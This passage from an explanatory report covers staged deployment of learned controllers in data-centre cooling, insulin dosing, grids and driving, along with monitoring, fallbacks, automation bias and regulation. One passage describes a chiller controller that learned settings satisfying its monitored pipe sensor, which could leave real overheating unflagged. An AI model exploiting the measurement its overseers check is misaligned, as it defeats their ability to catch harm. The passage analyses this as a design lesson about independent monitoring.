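Evidence from outside a trial can also end a comparison. In June 2020, another trial reported that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from severe COVID-19. REMAP-CAP was testing a related steroid, hydrocortisone, and its results so far gave a 93% probability that a fixed course was better than no steroid. This was below the trial's own threshold, but the investigators stopped assigning patients to no steroid because the uncertainty that had justified withholding it was gone. A controller that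 relied only on its own data would have kept assigning patients to that group.

Shifting the odds of assignment too quickly can leave a trial with too few patients on one treatment for a useful comparison. In 1985 Bartlett and colleagues tested a heart-lung machine on newborn babies with failing lungs, using a rule that raised the odds of assigning whichever treatment had succeeded. One baby received conventional treatment and died, and the 11 who received the machine survived. Many doctors did not accept a comparison with only one conventionally treated patient. A second trial followed, in which four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died. VASSPR avoided this problem because its schedule did not depend on the results.

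Changing odds can also create a false difference when conditions change over time. Suppose that treatments A and B are equally good, but deaths fall from 40% to 20% between the first and second halves of a trial because general care improves. Each half has 100 patients. The first half splits them evenly, and by chance B then looks promising, so the second half gives B to 80 patients and A to 20. Over the whole trial the expected death rates are

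A: (50 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2) / 70 = 34%

B: (50 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.2) / 130 = 28%

B appears to save six patients in every hundred only because more of its patients arrived later. Comparing patients within each period removes this error, and REMAP-CAP's analysis adjusts for time in this way. The adjustment needs some patients on each treatment in every period. A plant needs similar data, which it may lack if its controller explores less as its estimates become more certain. If the controller never tries the second-best setting during a summer, engineers have no data from that summer to compare it with the other settings.

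## Putting a learned controller into service

Putting a learned controller in charge of real equipment for the first time is an experiment, however carefully it was trained. Engineers limit the risk by giving the controller influence in stages and deciding after each stage whether to continue. Few learned controllers get far through these stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate because only one person classified the studies, using their abstracts.

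### The release sequence

The usual stages differ in who sets the equipment, and therefore in what engineers can learn from them:

| Stage | Who sets the equipment | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on held-out records | Nobody, since the events are past | Forbidden proposals, poor predictions | Results of actions nobody took |
| Shadow mode | The old controller | Late or missing live data, slow calculations | Results of the new controller's own actions |
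| Advice | A person who can refuse it | Results of accepted advice, reasons for refusals | Behaviour without that person |
| Control of a small part | The learned controller, with a fallback | Direct effects, faults in handing over | Effects at full scale, rare faults |
| Wider release | The learned controller at more sites | Rarer faults, differences between sites | Slow wear, future changes |

For the replay, engineers should hold out a continuous recent period. If they hold out random lines instead, the training data will contain a near-copy of almost every test line, recorded five minutes earlier, and the controller will look better than it is.

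Shadow mode adds a test under live conditions, in which the new controller proposes actions while the old one runs the plant. With one decision every five minutes, a 30-day month gives 8,640 decisions. A fault that produces an obviously wrong proposal once in 1,000 decisions will appear about nine times, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has only an 8% chance of appearing. The old controller also determines every situation in which the new one is tested. If the new controller proposes low flow all afternoon while the plant stays on high flow, the record contains dozens of proposals to switch to low flow but doesn't show how the plant would behave over an afternoon at low flow.

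Partial control finally shows what the controller's actions do, though the rest of the plant can hide some of the effects. In the Chinese data centre studied by Zhan and colleagues, the learned policy controlled four cooling units, then six, then all of them. If the policy slows the fans in the first four units too much, the conventionally controlled units may speed up and keep the room cool. Engineers who measured only those four units would overestimate the savings and would discover the overheating only when no conventional units remained to compensate. They therefore need to measure the whole room at every stage.

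Running a controller at more plants exposes rarer faults because it makes more decisions. At 100 plants, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions appears about every three and a half days. But all the plants share the fault, so engineers release an update to a few sites first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

### From advice to control at Google

Google has publicly described the later stages at its data centres. In 2016 DeepMind described a system that advised operators on cooling. Its neural networks learned from historical records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and settings, collected by thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check whether its advice would break an operating limit.

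DeepMind reported that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40% in a live test, which reduced the site's total energy overhead by 15%. The overhead fell by a smaller percentage because it also includes electrical losses and other uses. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 of its 112 units, or 1.6% of its electricity.

The public evidence for the 40% figure was a company post with a graph of one typical test day, on which the team switched the recommendations on and off. DeepMind promised a publication explaining the method. Jadhav and Liu report that critics later faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Outsiders can't check how the weather or the computing load affected the figure, though the criticism doesn't show that it is wrong. Luo and colleagues later described a similar algorithm in detail and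 reported savings of 9% and 13%, but these came from two other facilities, so they can't confirm the 40%.

Operators told the developers that carrying out the system's advice took too much effort. By 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment directly at several of Google's data centres. Operators still supervised it and could take back control at any time, although MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described it as managing the cooling "all by itself".

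Gamble and Gao (2018) list eight safety mechanisms in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Before acting, the system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The local control system in the data centre then checked the chosen action against its own limits. The cloud software and the plant communicated constantly, and continuous monitoring checked for violations. If one occurred, the plant switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules served as a backup, and a human override took precedence over everything else.

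The developers also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this meant smaller savings. Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. They attribute the improvement to the additional data, but they compared the system with the plant's performance before AI control, so changes in weather, load or equipment could also have contributed. The trial by Luo and colleagues, which used alternating days, was better designed to separate these causes.

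### When to hand control back

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over while the system can still recover. The condition is

time to notice + time to transfer + time to recover < time until harm

Suppose a server aisle is at 25°C and warming by half a degree a minute. It will reach its 27°C limit in four minutes. A monitor that checks every five minutes may detect the warming too late, while one that checks every 30 seconds leaves at least three and a half minutes to transfer control and let the fans cool the aisle.

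Common reasons to hand back control include a broken limit, missing or outdated measurements, a lost connection and a calculation that takes too long. Engineers may also end learned control when operating conditions differ too much from the training data, although the controller has to recognise this reliably. Hand-back criteria that are too strict cause needless transfers, each of which disturbs the plant.

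In the chiller trial, the old program ran each plant by default. The learned controller could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator turned a switch. Either the developers or the building-controls company could end learned control if they disliked what they saw. Once control had returned to the old program, someone had to turn the switch again to restore learned control. This kept the plant from switching back and forth between the two controllers while the original fault remained.

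A monitor can fail along with the sensor it relies on. Luo and colleagues describe chillers whose own temperature sensors read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. Operators used the pipe sensor to check a 45°F limit, and the learned controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe. The team presents this as a successful correction for poor calibration, which is right if the pipe sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was 2°F too warm and no alarm based on it would have gone off. A hand-back condition for a serious hazard therefore needs a second, independent measurement.

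The fallback also needs maintenance. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand lose practice, and old rules may not suit new equipment. Running the plant on the fallback for a scheduled day every few weeks tests it and lets engineers compare it again with the learned controller.

### Why approval is a weak check

A person who must approve each action may not have enough time or information to find errors. In the chiller trial, the controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, so a reviewer would have had to approve 3,456 settings a day. If nearly all of them are good, the reviewer learns to expect the next one to be good.

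Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Reading scans in a study differs from dosing patients on a ward, but the result shows that expertise alone does not protect people from bad advice.

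A high approval rate can mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is examining it closely. It also limits how many errors the reviewers can have caught. In a trial of the insulin adviser iNCDSS, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. If 2% of the recommendations (about 15) had been dangerous, the doctors could have stopped at most the eight they refused.

Hospitals can strengthen the check on automated advice by asking doctors to write down their own dose before they see it, at least for a random sample of patients. They can also test reviewers on past cases with errors added deliberately. Both methods reduce the time that automated advice saves, which is one of its main benefits. For fast decisions, automatic limits and a person who watches for trends are more realistic than having someone approve each decision.

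Operators may be losing confidence in AI. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data-centre operations fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline largely to growing awareness of new points of failure and of decisions that nobody can explain. Some distrust is useful if it makes people check AI decisions more carefully, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

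### Two insulin systems

Doctors get quicker feedback on insulin dosing than on most hospital treatment because they can measure blood glucose within hours. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed the RL-DITR system and tested it in steps. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment.

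The system combined a patient model, which learned to predict how glucose would respond to insulin, with a policy that learned by trying doses on that model. The policy also learned to imitate doctors, which helped keep its doses within a reasonable range. The patient model was far from exact, with an average error on held-out records of 2.13 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

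Each test after that answered a different question:

- On held-out records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.10 units on average. This measures how closely it resembled the doctors, whose doses may not have been the best ones.
- In 40 past cases, an expert panel chose reference doses. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
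- In a second group of 45 past patients from another hospital, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time, and about 66% when they repeated the review.
- In live use with 20 patients, doctors at the bedside first judged the advice and then judged it again at least two weeks later. By the second review they adopted 77.5% of the plans.
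- In a trial with 16 patients, doctors followed 90.2% of the advice over five days. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the rise in adoption during live use as growing trust. Trust can grow even if the doses don't improve, so the final trial is more informative because it measured patients' glucose. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose, and the time spent below the target range barely changed. But the trial had no comparison group. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, so many would have improved under ordinary care. Observing no severe episodes in only 16 patients is also compatible with a true rate as high as one patient in six.

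The same Shanghai hospital group tested iNCDSS in a randomised trial, but the published accounts don't support treating it as the next stage of RL-DITR. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, describe iNCDSS as a dosing model built by machine learning from health records. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, also calls it machine learning-driven. The trial report never calls iNCDSS reinforcement learning and doesn't cite the RL-DITR paper. The trial is therefore evidence about dosing advice learned from records, and can't show that reinforcement learning improves on other methods.

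In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to receive insulin doses from the AI system iNCDSS or from senior doctors for five days. Every morning, doctors reviewed the system's doses for the next 24 hours. Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points in favour of the system, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0.

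The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the system was not worse than the doctors by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case six points, or about 86 minutes a day. The system met this standard because the lower end of the interval was −2.7. The trial did not show that the system was better than the doctors, because the interval included zero.

Doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations, so the result mostly reflects the system's own doses. It doesn't justify removing the doctors, because the eight recommendations they refused may have been the most dangerous ones. Neither group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L), but with 75 patients on iNCDSS, the true rate could be as high as 4% by the 3/p rule. The trial also excluded people who had severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their stay. To use the system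 for these patients, a hospital would need new evidence, starting with shadow mode on their wards.

### Updating a controller after release

When monitoring shows that a frozen controller has become outdated, for example through more frequent hand-backs, engineers can retrain it. In principle, the retrained version has to start the release sequence again.

A controller that is retrained daily, as in the chiller trial, can't go through a three-month live comparison after every update. Tests like those Luo and colleagues wrote for their models can block an obviously bad update within minutes, but they can't provide the same evidence as a live comparison. Confidence in the updated controller therefore depends partly on confidence in the procedure for updating it.

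Engineers can match the amount of retesting to the change. A controller retrained on new data, with the same inputs, limits and purpose, may need only replay, a period in shadow mode and a release to one site. A new kind of action or a new group of patients needs fresh evidence from the stages where the controller's actions affect the system. Keeping a frozen copy running in shadow mode also helps, because a growing difference between its proposals and the learning controller's can reveal a gradual change that no single update would show.

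### What the rules require

Most regulation is written for products that stay the same until their makers change them. Lawmakers have made some allowance for planned changes, but much less for controllers that learn without limits set beforehand.

In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes covered by a *predetermined change control plan*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews along with the device. In its current guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

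The maker of an insulin adviser could, for example, plan to retrain it every six months on new records from the same kind of ward. The plan would specify the test data and the largest acceptable dosing error, and the maker wouldn't need another application to release a version that passed. It couldn't use the plan to start dosing patients outside the device's approved purpose. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but the maker must describe them and set the tests in advance. The legal exception is in force, while the guidance is a recommendation, although a maker who ignores it will have to persuade the FDA some other way.

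The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes safety components in the supply of electricity. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It also mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning in use.

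Neither article applied to high-risk systems in October 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most medical software belongs to the second group. Its makers must already follow the EU's medical device rules, which have their own requirements for significant changes.

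The AI Act largely leaves vehicles to separate approval laws. Many countries, including the EU's members, apply regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision by the driver, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting an emergency manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. At top speed it travels 361 metres in that time, so the automation must keep driving safely throughout. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems that require drivers to keep watching the road.

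Under Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer has to assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, get their agreement before installing it. This suits a fleet that sends recordings to engineers, who train and test a new version before sending it to every car, but a car that changed its own driving policy overnight would be hard to approve. A UN working party backed a broader regulation for automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not yet be in force in October. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard requires automated driving software to pass a driving test before sale.

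Power grid operators must follow binding rules about results, but the guidance on AI is mostly voluntary. EU operating rules make transmission operators responsible for keeping voltage within limits, whatever software they use. In North America, the mandatory standard CIP-010 requires utilities to authorise and document changes to the recorded configuration of their more important control systems. The standard was written for ordinary software, so a utility that retrained a neural network every night would have to work out which updates counted as changes.

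In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber-security agencies and their partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the systems that run industrial equipment. It advises operators to test AI before relying on it, keep people responsible for safety and make sure the plant can run safely when the AI fails. NERC, which sets North American grid standards, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but neither document is legally binding.

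### Choosing how the controller should learn

Whether live exploration is acceptable depends mainly on whether the system can recover from a mistake, whether a fallback can act in time, and whether the people at risk can consent. The potential gain depends on the coverage of the log, the quality of the simulator and the speed of feedback. Fast feedback can't make up for irreversible harm. If a log already covers the useful actions, there is little reason to explore, even where mistakes would do little harm.

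| | Chiller plant | Transmission voltage | Motorway driving | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovery from a mistake** | Usual, except for damaged equipment | Impossible once a cascade spreads | Often impossible after a crash | Often impossible |
| **Coverage of the log** | Poor if fixed rules ran the plant | Good for routine actions, poor for emergencies | Good for ordinary driving, poor for near-crashes | Uneven, with reasons often missing |
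| **Simulator** | Good if well calibrated | Good for steady conditions, weaker for cascades | Good for the car, weaker for other drivers | Poor |
| **Feedback** | Minutes for energy, years for wear | Seconds to minutes | Seconds, but deaths are very rare | Minutes for blood pressure, weeks for survival |
| **Fallback in time** | Yes | Only if automatic | Only if the car can stop safely by itself | Yes, with a clinician watching |
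| **Consent** | Owners and tenants can agree | Not from each customer | Not from other road users | Rare during shock, so others must decide |
| **Reasonable choice** | Records, then limited live exploration | Records and simulation, then advice and tested automatic control | Records and simulation, with frozen releases | Records to plan an approved randomised trial |

The chiller plant is the easiest case. Engineers can start from the old records, let the controller vary a few settings within tested ranges and return to the old program within minutes. They should exclude actions that might damage a compressor, such as frequent starts. Lazic and colleagues would skip the old records. Three hours of random settings gave them a better controller than a week of records, which is a good reason to explore early where the safe range of settings is already known. Jadhav and Liu consider the problems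 of reinforcement learning especially serious for supercomputers and prefer to optimise a physical model with standard mathematics. Where the equations are reliable, their approach is easier to check and may leave little for a learned controller to improve.

Cascading failures on the main transmission grid spread too fast for a voltage controller to learn there by exploration. A learned controller could first advise on routine settings, then switch a few reactors automatically within limits that engineers had tested in a dynamic simulator. The ordinary protection equipment would have to work independently of the controller. Shi and colleagues take a more permissive view in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2021). They restrict the form of the policy so that, under their model of the network, voltages remain stable whatever the algorithm learns.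 This could eventually allow live learning on local distribution networks. But they tested it only in simulation, and the guarantee does not cover a plant whose protection settings differ from the official ones.

An automated motorway-driving function has plentiful records to learn from and a workable fallback, because the car can slow down and stop. But other road users can't refuse to take part in experiments, and random steering at 130 kilometres per hour could kill someone before a driver reacts. The manufacturer can learn from the fleet's records without experimenting. The main disagreement is about when to release the result. Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many more deaths than releasing cars only somewhat safer than human drivers. Their argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer, and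 evidence about deaths is slow to collect. It supports releasing a tested version earlier but gives no reason to let each car experiment.

The vasopressor dose is the hardest case because a learned policy needs an approved randomised trial before doctors rely on it, and such a trial normally requires consent. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass argued in *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care* (2014) that hospitals with strong ethical oversight could simplify consent for many comparisons of ordinary treatments, and might not need it for some.

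That argument has some force when both options are already common, as the two thresholds in VASSPR were. Patients would otherwise receive one or the other according to their doctor's habits, and nobody would learn from the difference. A learned policy could choose within the range of common practice if investigators set the probability of each option and the stopping rules before the trial. The argument doesn't extend to a dose outside that range, which would expose patients to a risk they wouldn't face in routine care.
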